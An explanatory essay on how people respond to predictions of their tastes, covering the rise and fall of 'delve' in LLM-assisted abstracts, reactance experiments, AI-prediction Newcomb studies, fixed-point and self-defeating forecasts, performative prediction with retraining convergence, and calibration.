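Language models did much to spread certain words. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, words such as "delve" became much more common in academic writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts. From the sudden excess of certain words, it estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

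In early 2024, people began to point out publicly that ChatGPT favours certain words, such as "delve". Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and several other conspicuous words became markedly less frequent in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon afterwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to become more frequent.

All three triggers were present. The assistant supplied the word, which resembles catering, the word spread from paper to paper, and then critics announced the pattern. The word had been spreading for a year before it declined, which suggests that the announcement mattered. But the critics were describing a habit of the software, not telling any particular writer what they would like, so the case is only a loose parallel to an app that shows a listener a profile of her taste.

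It is also unclear whether anyone's taste changed. Authors may have come to find "delve" ugly or stale. Juzek and Ward (2025) offer a hint of this in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* Participants in their exploratory online study seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other words that language models overuse. Their tests of different models were also consistent with the idea that training on human ratings had encouraged such words. If so, readers came to notice a word that raters had once liked, or at least not minded, and judged the text worse for it.

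Fear of detection explains the decline at least as well. An author who let a chatbot write her abstract has a reason to delete "delve" even if she likes it, because the word could give her away. So does an author who has always used the word, because readers may now think she used a chatbot. Her worry is very similar to the one Berger and Heath proposed for the wristbands, where students didn't want to be mistaken for geeks. The continued rise of "significant" fits fear of detection and distaste equally well, since the word is too common to raise suspicion and people don't easily tire of a word they barely notice.

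The models were also changing. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and a model that uses "delve" less often would make the word rarer in papers even if authors did nothing to avoid it. Geng and Trotta suggest that authors adapted by selecting among outputs or editing them. The speed of the decline makes that plausible, but word counts from finished abstracts can't show whether authors removed the word or the model produced it less often. A better test would be to give people drafts from one unchanged model and compare how often they remove the word from private notes and from papers. If they remove it only from papers, distaste is probably not the main reason.

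### Who abandons, and what they abandon

Berger and Heath's questionnaires give the most detail on which groups make people abandon a taste by adopting it, although the respondents were only guessing at their own behaviour. In one, 34 students imagined that another group had started using a private catchphrase they shared with their friends. They expected to use the phrase less in response to 14 of the 15 groups they considered. Janitors and 30-year-old middle managers put them off most, and Stanford athletes least. Students were more willing to drop the phrase if they disliked the group or saw it as unlike themselves. The group's social status made no reliable difference, which counts against models in which the upper class drops tastes simply because the lower class adopts them.

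In a national sample of 163 adults, who each named a group they didn't belong to, the effect of dissimilarity from the group on dropping a taste held up, but the effect of disliking the group did not. Respondents seemed to worry mainly that others would draw the wrong conclusions about them. Liking a group doesn't remove that worry. For example, a new professor may be fond of graduate students and still not want to dress like one.

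Names given to both boys and girls test this idea with real choices. If parents of boys avoided names that had become popular for girls, a name's popularity with one sex should fall as it rises with the other. *The Stability of Androgynous Names* finds that most such names rise and fall in popularity for both sexes together. Some well-known names that did switch, including Leslie and Ashley, were part of a broader shift toward girls' names ending in a long "e" sound. Apparent avoidance of another group's tastes can therefore come from a trend that has little to do with either group.

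Whether people drop a taste depends as much on the kind of good as on who else adopts it. Berger and Heath asked 132 students what share of another group would have to copy their preference before they considered dropping it. For dish soap and DVD players, students said they wouldn't switch even if the whole group had the same one. They said they would consider changing a hairstyle once 54% of business executives, 72% of inner-city teenagers or 71% of Princeton students had copied it. Favourite musicians and genres ranked close to jackets and hairstyles among the preferences people use most to judge others.

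The evidence that people abandon tastes once they spread is strongest for goods that others can see and judge the owner by. A bicycle light is visible, but few people judge its owner by it. People judge each other by their music, but they may not know what someone plays through headphones. Winet's players avoided others' finds even in private, but they were choosing something new, not giving up something they already liked.

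The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The two dormitories differed by about 26 percentage points, but with so few students the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. Even in the dormitory beside the geeks, about 13 of the 19 wearers kept their wristbands on. In Winet's video experiment, the gap was 10 points, and the choice was imagined. Book ratings fell by a quarter of a point, but an unknown part of that fall came from readers who were never likely to enjoy the books, so the part due to snobbery must be smaller unless something else was pushing ratings up.

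## How people respond when told what they will choose

A person can turn against a prediction just because someone has told her what it is, even if nobody else has acted on it. The usual explanation is reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom, which the American psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966.

*Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) retells the story of a Mr Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes putters in his workshop instead. One Sunday, Mrs Smith announces that he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He might well have played anyway, but now he wants to much less, and the workshop becomes the place he most wants to be.

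Mrs Smith's order resembles a correct prediction because it matches her husband's usual preference, but it is still an order. If she had only said she expected him to play golf, he could have gone to the workshop without an argument. A prediction leaves every option open, so it can provoke reactance only if the hearer takes it as pressure or as a sign that their choices are less free than they thought.

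Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues explain in *Don’t Tread on Me* (2026) that people react more strongly to severe threats and to messages that seem intended to persuade them. They may then do what someone has restricted, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. For example, underage American college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also become hostile to whoever made the threat, or find the restricted option more attractive. If a prediction that Mr Smith will choose golf threatens his freedom to choose the workshop, the workshop should become more attractive to him, so reactance could change what he likes as well as what he does.

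Boomerang effects don't always appear. *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, found no shift in attitudes away from a threatening message in its main analysis. Psychologists also don't agree on how reactance works. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, call theorising about the process incomplete and largely speculative. They suggest that a forbidden option can seem especially good for one goal because it harms another, as when a mother's warnings make a woman more attractive to her son.

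### A model of defying a correct forecast

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes*, model a person who dislikes a forecast because it makes her doubt her freedom. She chooses an action x, a number between 0 and 1, to get the highest value of

U = u(x) − αx + v(p)

Here u(x) is the benefit of the action, which never falls as x rises, and αx is the loss from it, which rises at the steady rate α. If x is the share of some money that she gives away, u(x) is her satisfaction at giving and αx is the satisfaction she loses by having less money. In the last term, which has nothing to do with giving, p is how likely she thinks it is that she has free will, as opposed to being predictable. The pleasure she takes in that belief is v(p), which rises with p.

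With no forecast, her choice tells her nothing about whether she is predictable. The last term stays the same whatever she does, and she picks the x that makes u(x) − αx largest, written x*. Now suppose someone forecasts exactly x*. She thinks free people often depart from forecasts and predictable people rarely do, so the gap between her action and the forecast becomes evidence about which kind of person she is. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, her new belief in her freedom is

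p′ = p · P(x | free) / [p · P(x | free) + (1 − p) · P(x | predictable)]

P(x | free) is the chance that a free person would choose x after hearing the forecast, x*, and P(x | predictable) is the same chance for a predictable person. The further a person's choice is from x*, the higher p′, the updated probability that she is free. She therefore has a new reason to depart from the forecast.

A made-up case with two options shows the trade-off. Our listener can play an obscure band, which she would enjoy by 10 units, or a famous one, which she would enjoy by 8. Complete confidence in her own freedom is worth 6 units to her, and she starts half sure, which is worth 3. With no forecast, the obscure band gives her a total of 13 and the famous one 11, so she would play the obscure band. Now suppose the app shows her a forecast that she will do so, and she thinks a free person would do as forecast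 40% of the time and a predictable person 80%. If she plays the obscure band, her belief in her freedom falls from one half to one third, and her total is 12. If she plays the famous band, the belief rises to three quarters, and her total is 12.5. She therefore plays the famous band, although the forecast would have been right if she hadn't seen it, and ends up with less than the 13 she would have had without it.

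A wrong forecast would have pleased her. If the app had predicted the famous band, she could have played the obscure one, felt freer, and finished with 14.5.

Throughout the example, she would enjoy the obscure band more by the same 10 units. The announcement changes her choice but not her taste, whereas in Brehm's story golf itself becomes less appealing. If the model is right, she should go back to the obscure band once nobody is predicting what she will play.

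Some parts of the model are less convincing. Gorny and colleagues add that people with a stronger prior belief in their freedom will depart further from the forecast, but this can't be true at every level of belief, because a person who is already certain learns nothing from either choice. With the percentages above, someone who starts at 50% ends up 42 points more confident by defying the forecast than by fulfilling it. For someone who starts at 99%, the gap is under 2 points. The model also requires a person to treat her departure from the forecast as evidence that she is free, even though she departed from it to give herself that evidence.

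Some research supports the idea that people connect freedom with being hard to predict. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others*, which reports three replications of an experiment by Pronin and Kugler, describes their suggestion that people who see their own decisions as less predictable than other people's also believe they have more choice and control. But people can believe this and still be unwilling to give up anything they like in order to protect the belief.

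### Going against the prediction

The closest test on a matter of taste dates from 1975. As Gorny and colleagues describe it, Hannah and colleagues gave participants a personality test and had them choose repeatedly between two card designs. The researchers then claimed to have predicted the next choices with low, medium or high accuracy. Participants told that the accuracy was medium or high chose against the predictions more often than those told it was low.

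This fits the model, since matching a poor forecaster's guess is only weak evidence that a person is predictable. But the participants had little reason to do as predicted. They received the same payment whatever they chose, and someone who slightly prefers one card design loses almost nothing by picking the other. The researchers had also misled them about the predictions and their accuracy. A person who picks the other card to defy the prediction may not like it any more than before.

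Fitzsimons and Lehmann studied advice, which puts more pressure on people than a prediction alone does. In their first experiment, 130 students read about four possible granola bars. Bar C had a higher taste score than bar B (9 out of 10 versus 8) and fewer calories (220 versus 365). Bar A also had a higher taste score than bar D (7.5 versus 6) and fewer calories (125 versus 150). The reasonable choices were therefore A and C, and all but six students chose one of them.

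Before choosing, each student read a strong recommendation for or against either B or C, from a health and fitness magazine or from an ordinary shopper at a taste test. When the magazine advised against C, 93% of students chose it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. The shopper's opinion of C made almost no difference, with about 60% choosing it either way. The magazine's praise for B, the plainly worse bar, also pushed students toward C, which 87% chose.

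The students reacted against the magazine when it contradicted a view they had probably already formed. When the magazine agreed that C was a good bar, C did no worse than after the shopper's praise. So these students did not behave like Mr Smith, whose wife told him to do what he often did anyway. Fitzsimons and Lehmann thought welcome advice might sometimes provoke reactance too, but they left the question to later research.

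The result suggests that people are more likely to defy a wrong prediction than a right one. A student who insists on C after the magazine has dismissed it is sticking to her own taste. If our listener's app told her she had outgrown obscure bands, she might play more of them for the same reason.

Three further experiments tested whether reactance was the cause. In one, some of the 90 students expected they might receive the bars they chose, while others expected a bar picked at random. After advice against C, 95% of those with a real choice chose it, compared with 44% of the others. In another, 119 students filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted." After advice against C, 79% of the more reactant half chose it, compared with 36% of the less reactant half. The final experiment replaced granola bars with small cars and the health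 magazine with a car magazine, and the corresponding figures were 92% and 52%.

The groups were small, with about 16 students each in the first experiment. None of the experiments had a group that received no advice, so the shopper's recommendations have to serve as a rough baseline. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also inferred the students' initial preferences from earlier testing and the design of the options, without asking each student. Still, the pattern held for two kinds of product. Students also disliked receiving contrary advice. In the first experiment, they rated their satisfaction with choosing at 4.7 out of 10 when the magazine advised against C and 8.8 when it recommended C.

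People may also make themselves hard to predict when they think a prediction could help a rival. In *Being Unpredictable Friend or Foe Matters*, Ybarra, Keller and colleagues (2010) put participants in a competitive or cooperative setting, then had them draw a moth's flight path as a separate task. The competitors drew paths that varied more and were harder to predict. In a second experiment, people who expected to compete described themselves as harder to predict, less willing to open up and more willing to mislead. *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* reports that people timed their button presses much more predictably when cooperating with a partner than when competing.

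The University of Michigan's announcement of the moth study, *Can companies really predict what we like online* (2010), applied the findings to online shops. Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks, one of the researchers, warned companies to think twice about showing off their predictions unless customers see them as "a benevolent partner". This is a guess about shoppers, since the experiments tested about 200 students and didn't involve a shop. The summaries also don't mention telling participants what they were predicted to choose. The studies suggest that competition makes people evasive, and a listener might react the same way if she thinks her app is learning her taste to sell her things.

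### Staying put or going along

Gorny and colleagues tested their model with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. They trained software on about 15,700 decisions from earlier games. The software used a person's age, income, number of siblings and similar facts to predict whether she would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. They then recruited 754 people in the United States and Britain to play with 200 points, worth £2. Some of them first read a prediction, such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points."

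Seeing the prediction did not push people significantly out of the predicted range. On balance, gifts fell short of the range by 4.3 percentage points among people who saw the software's prediction directly and by 2.9 points among those who saw none, a difference chance could easily produce. But people who saw the prediction did give less: 31.5% of the money, compared with 35.8% among those who saw none. Both results could hold because the ranges were wide, so someone who had meant to give half could give 40% and stay within the predicted range.

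The model can't explain why people became less generous, because they could feel just as free by giving more than predicted. It is also unclear whether the prediction caused the drop. In another version, the researchers presented an earlier participant as an expert, who decided whether players would see predictions. Players who learned that the expert had judged the tool unhelpful, and so saw no prediction, gave only about 29%. Gorny and colleagues think these players were retaliating for what they saw as unkind treatment. If people give less both when they receive a prediction and when someone withholds one, the smaller gifts are poor evidence that they want to defy predictions.

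The researchers found more defiance in a follow-up analysis of players who scored above the median for reactance. Their gifts fell short of the predicted range by 5.2 points when they saw the software's prediction and by 1.6 points when they saw none. The other players showed no significant effect. This resembles the granola bar result, but the players answered the reactance questions after the game, which could have affected their answers. Among the highly reactant players, too, the largest shortfall, about 8 points, came from those whose expert had withheld the prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues note a dispute about whether such questionnaires measure a stable trait or only people's emotions.

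Gorny and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates the true effect, because the predictions were vague and the software was only 62% accurate in testing. A precise and correct prediction might well bother people more. Predicting the middle range for everybody would have been more accurate than using the software, since by the researchers' own count roughly 70% of the data lay in that range.

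Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, found that people changed their choices to suit a prediction they had not seen. Across four studies, 1,305 participants faced versions of Newcomb's problem. In the main version, box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking box B alone.

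In the first study, 41% of players left the dollar behind and took only box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had set the contents. In a larger study, the figures were 42 to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random device. None of the studies used a real predictor, so only the players' beliefs could have produced the difference.

If these players treat their choice as a clue to what is in the box, taking box B alone pays more on average only when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. If the AI is right with probability q, box B alone pays an average of 3q, and both boxes pay 1 + 3(1 − q). Players in the larger study put the AI's accuracy at about 62%, which gives an average of $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for two. Naito and Shirado propose that people also want their action to be consistent with what they expect the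 AI to have predicted, which they call predictive binding.

In a third study, participants read about situations such as a job interview and a choice of mobile data coupons. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice 11% of the time without a prediction, 27% when an AI predicted their behaviour and 37% when a human expert did. So the effect doesn't depend on the predictor being an AI. In the first two studies, beliefs about free will were unrelated to players' choices, whereas in Gorny and colleagues' model people react to a forecast only because of such beliefs.

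These results show that people can defer to a predictor, but they are weaker evidence that people conform to a prediction. The players didn't know what the AI had predicted, and they stood to gain $3 if it had predicted the single box. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, its apparent accuracy rose from 49% to 69%, although it never learned anything. Naito and Shirado call this self-fulfilling, but these players also kept finding box B empty, which alone could lead a player to start taking the dollar.

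*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research by Cosley and colleagues in 2003 and Adomavicius and colleagues in 2013 showing that when people rate films, seeing a predicted rating draws their own ratings toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, if a viewer would have given a film three stars but sees a prediction of four, she might settle on three and a half. The prediction's error is then halved, even though the software's model of her taste is no better.

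A viewer who rates a film higher after seeing a high predicted rating may not have enjoyed it any more than she otherwise would have. Enjoyment is hard to turn into a number, and Chen and colleagues note that people give the same film different ratings on different occasions. If a viewer is unsure what rating to give, a predicted rating on the screen can determine which one she chooses. Chen and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Aridor and colleagues on MovieLens, a film-rating site, in which recommendations changed what members expected to like and what they watched.

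Members who let a prediction sway them are often deferring to something that knows less than they do. Chen and colleagues compared 551 guesses that MovieLens members made about how they would rate films they hadn't seen with the ratings they later gave. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, while the site's predictions managed 0.34. (A correlation of 1 would mean that guesses and ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

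### What decides the direction

People seem to resist a prediction when they have a preference and a freedom to defend. The students who insisted on bar C had formed a preference, a credible source had rejected it, and they were free to choose. Someone giving stars to a film may have no exact number in mind, and the number on the screen doesn't restrict her. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which controlling messages provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain. In people who felt uncertain, those messages provoked no more reactance than supportive ones did. If the same is true of uncertainty about a particular taste, people with strong tastes should be more likely to defy a prediction, and people with vague ones more likely to drift toward it.

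People's responses also depend on what they gain from being predictable. In the box game, players who trusted the AI could hope for $3 if it predicted they would take one box. Partners timing their actions together do better if each can anticipate the other, while rivals do better if they can't be predicted. Our listener has a reason to be predictable if the app uses her taste to find music for her, but a reason to hide her taste if she thinks the app will use it to charge her more.

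A reputation for accuracy can lead people to go along with a prediction or against it. It made Hannah's participants go against the predictions more often, when doing so lost them nothing. In the box game, a player who believed the AI was accurate thought she might lose the $3 by taking both boxes. The reputation makes a prediction matter more to the person who hears it, but her response depends on what she stands to gain or lose.

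Averages can be misleading because people react differently to the same message. The same advice against bar C persuaded some students, while others reacted against it. If a company announced its predictions to a million listeners, some might rebel and others go along, leaving the average unchanged. The company might then wrongly conclude that nobody minded.

Very little of this evidence concerns taste. Researchers mostly observed people dividing money, choosing between boxes, or comparing products by calories and horsepower. The studies of card designs and film ratings come closest, but their results point in opposite directions. In both, people's choices or ratings could have changed without any change in what they liked. Many of the experiments were also short. A typical dictator game session lasted around ten minutes, while our listener's taste for obscure bands shifted over months.

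The nearest real case is the line in a Spotify profile that describes what a listener likes. If the line is correct, it matches her own preferences, and the granola-bar experiments give little reason to expect a backlash. It also doesn't require her to do anything. Hannah's results suggest that she might object to being so predictable, especially if she is a reactant person who prides herself on unusual taste. A few listeners would probably play something else for an evening to prove the app wrong, and most would carry on as before. A listener who did the opposite every time would be a harder problem, because if the app showed her a prediction of which of two bands she was about to play, she would play the other.

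## When a prediction can stay true after people respond to it

If a listener is told which of two bands she is about to play, and she always plays the other, every such prediction will be false. Most people respond less stubbornly, and a forecaster who knows how they respond can often adjust the prediction so that it comes true. Suppose a music app tells its users every Monday what share of them will play a certain song that week, and some users avoid songs they expect to be popular. If the app announces 0%, 80% of users play the song, and each percentage point added to the announcement lowers that share by half a point. If the app announces 80%, only 40% will play the song, but if it announces 53%, about 53% will.

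### The fixed-point argument

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, showed that a correct announcement exists under a fairly weak condition. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on what it predicts, from a public one, which can change it. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's simple form of the argument shared by the 1954 papers, a response function, R, gives the outcome that follows each public prediction. A forecaster who announces p gets the outcome R(p), so the announcement comes true if R(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point.

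Suppose predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. If the forecaster announces 0, the outcome can't be lower than the announcement, and if she announces 1, it can't be higher. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the outcome minus the announcement changes gradually as the announcement rises from 0 to 1. This difference starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, so it must be zero somewhere, and there the prediction comes true. Simon makes the argument with a drawing, in which any line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal.

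The argument covers voters who flock to the predicted winner as well as voters who rally to the underdog. It refutes Morgenstern's claim that a widely accepted forecast must defeat itself, but it doesn't show which announcement is correct. The forecaster needs to know R to find the correct one, and a good private prediction is a poor substitute. If 70% of the app's users would have played the song with no announcement, 70% is the correct private prediction, but announcing it would lower the share to 45%.

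More than one prediction might also come true if announced. If users like to play what others are playing, 10% might play a song if the app announces that 10% will, and 90% might play it if the app announces 90%. Choosing which prediction to announce would then determine whether the song became a hit, so a public prediction can be perfectly accurate and still influence what people choose.

Continuity is a reasonable assumption about some crowds but not about many individuals. For example, a user might play a song only if the announced share is below 50%, so her response jumps from yes to no at that point. If a million users have different cut-offs, spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the share who play the song falls smoothly as the announced share rises, but if they all have the same cut-off, it drops from 100% to 0% there.

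Jumps also occur when an institution acts on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps if the predicted chance falls below a set level. Schools often give extra help to students below such a level. A playlist with room for thirty songs also has a cut-off. A tiny change in a song's score can move the song from thirtieth place to thirty-first, so the listener never hears it.

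### A listener whom no forecast fits

An invented example shows how a jump can rule out every correct forecast. Our listener would ideally give half of her listening time to little-known bands. Call this ideal share t, so t = 0.5, and call the share she actually chooses x. The app announces a forecast, f, of what x will be, and she enjoys proving it wrong, as a person might who wants to feel free. Her utility is

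U = −(x − t)² + 0.4|x − f|

Here −(x − t)² is what she loses by moving away from her ideal, and 0.4|x − f| is her pleasure at missing the forecast. If she goes above the forecast, her best choice is 0.7, where the loss from a small step further from her ideal would equal the gain from missing the forecast by more. If she goes below it, her best choice is 0.3. The two choices are equally far from her ideal, so she picks whichever is further from the forecast.

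| Announced forecast | Her choice | Error | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

She picks 0.7 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.3 after any forecast above it, so no forecast is right. The error is smallest at 0.5, so an app that minimised error would announce 0.5, the forecast that leaves her worst off, while an absurd forecast would please her most.

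It is less clear whether she would prefer no forecast. Without one, she would choose exactly 0.5 and get a utility of 0, slightly below the 0.04 she gets from the most accurate forecast. But this formula includes the pleasure of defying a forecast and leaves out any annoyance at hearing one. If that annoyance lowered her utility by more than 0.04, she would be better off without a forecast.

The lack of a correct forecast doesn't always matter much, either. If we replace 0.4 with a smaller positive number, c, she picks either 0.5 + c/2 or 0.5 − c/2. A perfect forecast is still impossible, but with c = 0.02 the best forecast is off by only 0.01, and no app could measure her taste that precisely.

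### The paradox of predictability

Someone who knows this listener's rule can predict her perfectly in private. A friend who sees the app announce 0.4 can write "0.7" on a slip of paper and be right. The friend would fail only if the listener had to see the slip first.

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a person determined to defy predictions could escape a predictor who knew everything relevant about them, even in a fully deterministic world. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. The same problem arises with a lamp wired to turn on when someone enters the prediction "off" and to turn off when someone enters "on". An engineer can work out what the lamp will do after either entry, but can't enter a correct prediction.

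Philosophers disagree about what follows from such devices. Jenann Ismael has used them to argue against the view that laws of nature govern what happens. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Victor Gijsbers instead traces the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A common version of that proof uses a program that takes in a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite.

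For predicting tastes, the comparison with Turing is more useful because it separates knowing what someone will do from telling them. A preference-learning system could have complete information about our listener and still have no forecast that would stay true once she heard it. The system could withhold its forecast, but it also has to choose her playlist, and she can guess much of the forecast from that. A prediction that never influenced the playlist would be private in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, but it would be of no use to her.

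### Stable points and optima

A recommender makes a separate prediction for each person instead of announcing one number to everyone. All these predictions come from one large set of adjustable numbers, or parameters, written θ. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who founded the field of performative prediction, therefore asked how the data as a whole depend on θ. They described this dependence with a distribution map, D. When engineers deploy a model with parameters θ, the data that appear have the distribution D(θ). A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on one piece of data, z.

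There are then two ways for a model to be the best. A stable point, θ_S, is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S)

A performative optimum, θ_O, has the lowest error after people have responded to it:

θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

To test whether a model is at a stable point, engineers compare it with other models on the same data. They can do this with data they already have, by refitting the model and checking whether it changes. Testing for an optimum requires knowing how the data would change with each model, and existing data don't show how people would have responded to a different one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

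Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use an example about a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The example can be restated in terms of music. Suppose a model predicts that fans of guitar music will play a new song with probability 0.5 + θ, and everyone else with probability 0.5 − θ. The app promotes the song to people who are predicted to like it, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. The true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ for the fans and 0.3 − 0.2θ for everyone else.

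The stable point is θ = 0.25, where the model predicts that 75% of the fans will play the song, and 75% do. The optimum is θ = 1/3, where the model predicts 83% and only 77% do. The prediction at the optimum is further from the actual share, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. The higher prediction makes the fans behave more alike, so each of them is easier to predict. Part of the improvement therefore comes from steering the fans rather than learning about them.

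Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that, for suitable loss functions, every stable point lies close to every optimum when people's responses to the model change the data only slightly. Our contrarian listener is an extreme case of a strong response. The optimal forecast for her is 0.5, but she has no stable point.

### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data it produces, fit a new model to those data and deploy that. If repeated retraining comes to rest, it does so at a stable point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point, whatever model it starts from, if

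ε < γ/β

In this condition, ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift when the model changes by one unit. Shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution of data into another, counting both how much is moved and how far. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit, and β is the most that a one-unit change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. The fitted model moves less in response to new data when γ is high, and can move more when β is high.

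Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original value. For ordinary squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means retraining converges if the data move less than the model does.

The announcements about a song show why. Let θ be the share of users whom the app expects to play it, and let the share who do so be

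R(θ) = a − bθ

Here b measures how strongly people turn away from what they expect to be popular, and it equals the sensitivity, ε. The fixed point is a/(1 + b). If the app announces last week's result each Monday, the gap between the announcement and the fixed point is multiplied by −b every week, so the announcement alternates between too high and too low.

With a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, an app that starts by announcing 80% goes on to announce 35%, 57.5%, 46.3% and 51.9%, closing in on 50%. With a = 1 and b = 1, it alternates between 80% and 20% forever. With a = 1.25 and b = 1.5, the swings grow. An app that starts at 60%, close to the correct 50%, goes on to 35%, 72.5% and 16.3%. The next result would be just over 100%, which is impossible. If we limit values to between 0% and 100%, the app then alternates between 100% and 0% forever.

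In that last case, an announcement of 50% would come true, but retraining moves too far each time to reach it. The app could instead move only 40% of the way from its last announcement to the latest result. If it started by announcing 60%, the result would be 35%, and the app would lower its announcement by 40% of the 25-point gap, to exactly 50%. With b = 1.5, any step of less than 80% of the gap would eventually reach 50%.

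In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) fit each new model to data from the latest round and several earlier ones, and prove that this converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining does.

Smaller steps can prevent overshooting, but they can't create a fixed point where none exists. If the app moves its forecast 40% of the way toward our contrarian listener's behavior each time, the forecast ends up alternating between 0.45 and 0.55, while she alternates between 0.7 and 0.3.

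None of the experiments on taste described so far measured b. Doing so would require showing comparable groups different forecasts of the same choice. Most found modest average reactions to a prediction, so b may often be well below 1 for announcements. It could be different for spread, because people then react to one another as well as to the app.

### Responses with memory and other extensions

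Using a distribution map means assuming that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whether people are new to the model or have used it for a year. This doesn't fit a listener who enjoys a playlist in its first week and is tired of it by the tenth.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms*, Farina and Perdomo describe an extension from 2022 by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj, in which the data move only part of the way towards their new position each round:

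D_t = (1 − α)D_{t−1} + αD(θ_t)

D_t is the data in round t, and α is the share of the adjustment that people make in one round. In the song example, slow adjustment can remove the swings. If users make 40% of their adjustment each week and the app always announces last week's result, the numbers are the same as for the cautious app. Slow adjustment to the current forecast is different from the delay in Touboul's model of hipsters, who kept overshooting because they reacted fully to old news.

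Memory can also make a system appear to discover a taste that it helped to form. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models listeners whose tastes drift towards whatever the software recommends. The software is built on the assumption that tastes never change. Under some conditions it still learns the population's preferences correctly, but by then its own recommendations have partly shaped them.

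Another extension deals with data that a straight line can't separate, such as likes and dislikes that depend on combinations of features. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, measure sensitivity, ε, by how much the model's prediction errors change when the data shift. Their condition for retraining to settle is εC < 1, where C is the weight that engineers give to fitting the data instead of keeping the model simple. Engineers can therefore make retraining settle by lowering C, but the model then fits the data less closely. At C = 0 it would be perfectly stable, but only because its predictions would not depend on people's data at all.

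### Forecasts that are right on average

A forecaster who can't be right every time might aim to be calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as she said they would. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain.

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) asked whether a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about how events come about. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which decides whether it rains. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the stated chance of rain is below 50%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster picks her forecasts partly at random, she can bring the stated chances and the actual frequencies as close together as she likes.

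This guarantee holds only if the forecaster and the person decide at the same time, as Foster and Hart (2018) explain in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*. Our listener may know the app's method and its whole record, but she must not see tonight's forecast before she picks a band. If she sees it, she can play an obscure band exactly when the app puts the chance of that below 50%, and randomising no longer helps. An app that shows its forecasts to listeners before they choose therefore can't rely on Foster and Vohra's result.

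Foster and Hart found a weaker guarantee, called smooth calibration, that holds even if the contrarian listener sees the forecast first. It pools forecasts that are nearly the same, so 49.99% and 50.01% count together. Suppose the app forecasts 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The listener plays an obscure band only on even days, which is half the time, so the pooled forecasts of about 50% match what she does. The app needs no randomness to achieve this. Taken separately, though, the forecasts are far off, because she plays an obscure band every time the app forecasts 49.99% and never when it forecasts 50.01%.

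*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys a family of methods that work in a similar way. Defensive forecasting uses each new forecast to correct for past errors. It makes no assumption about the future, so the person may choose what to do after seeing the forecast.

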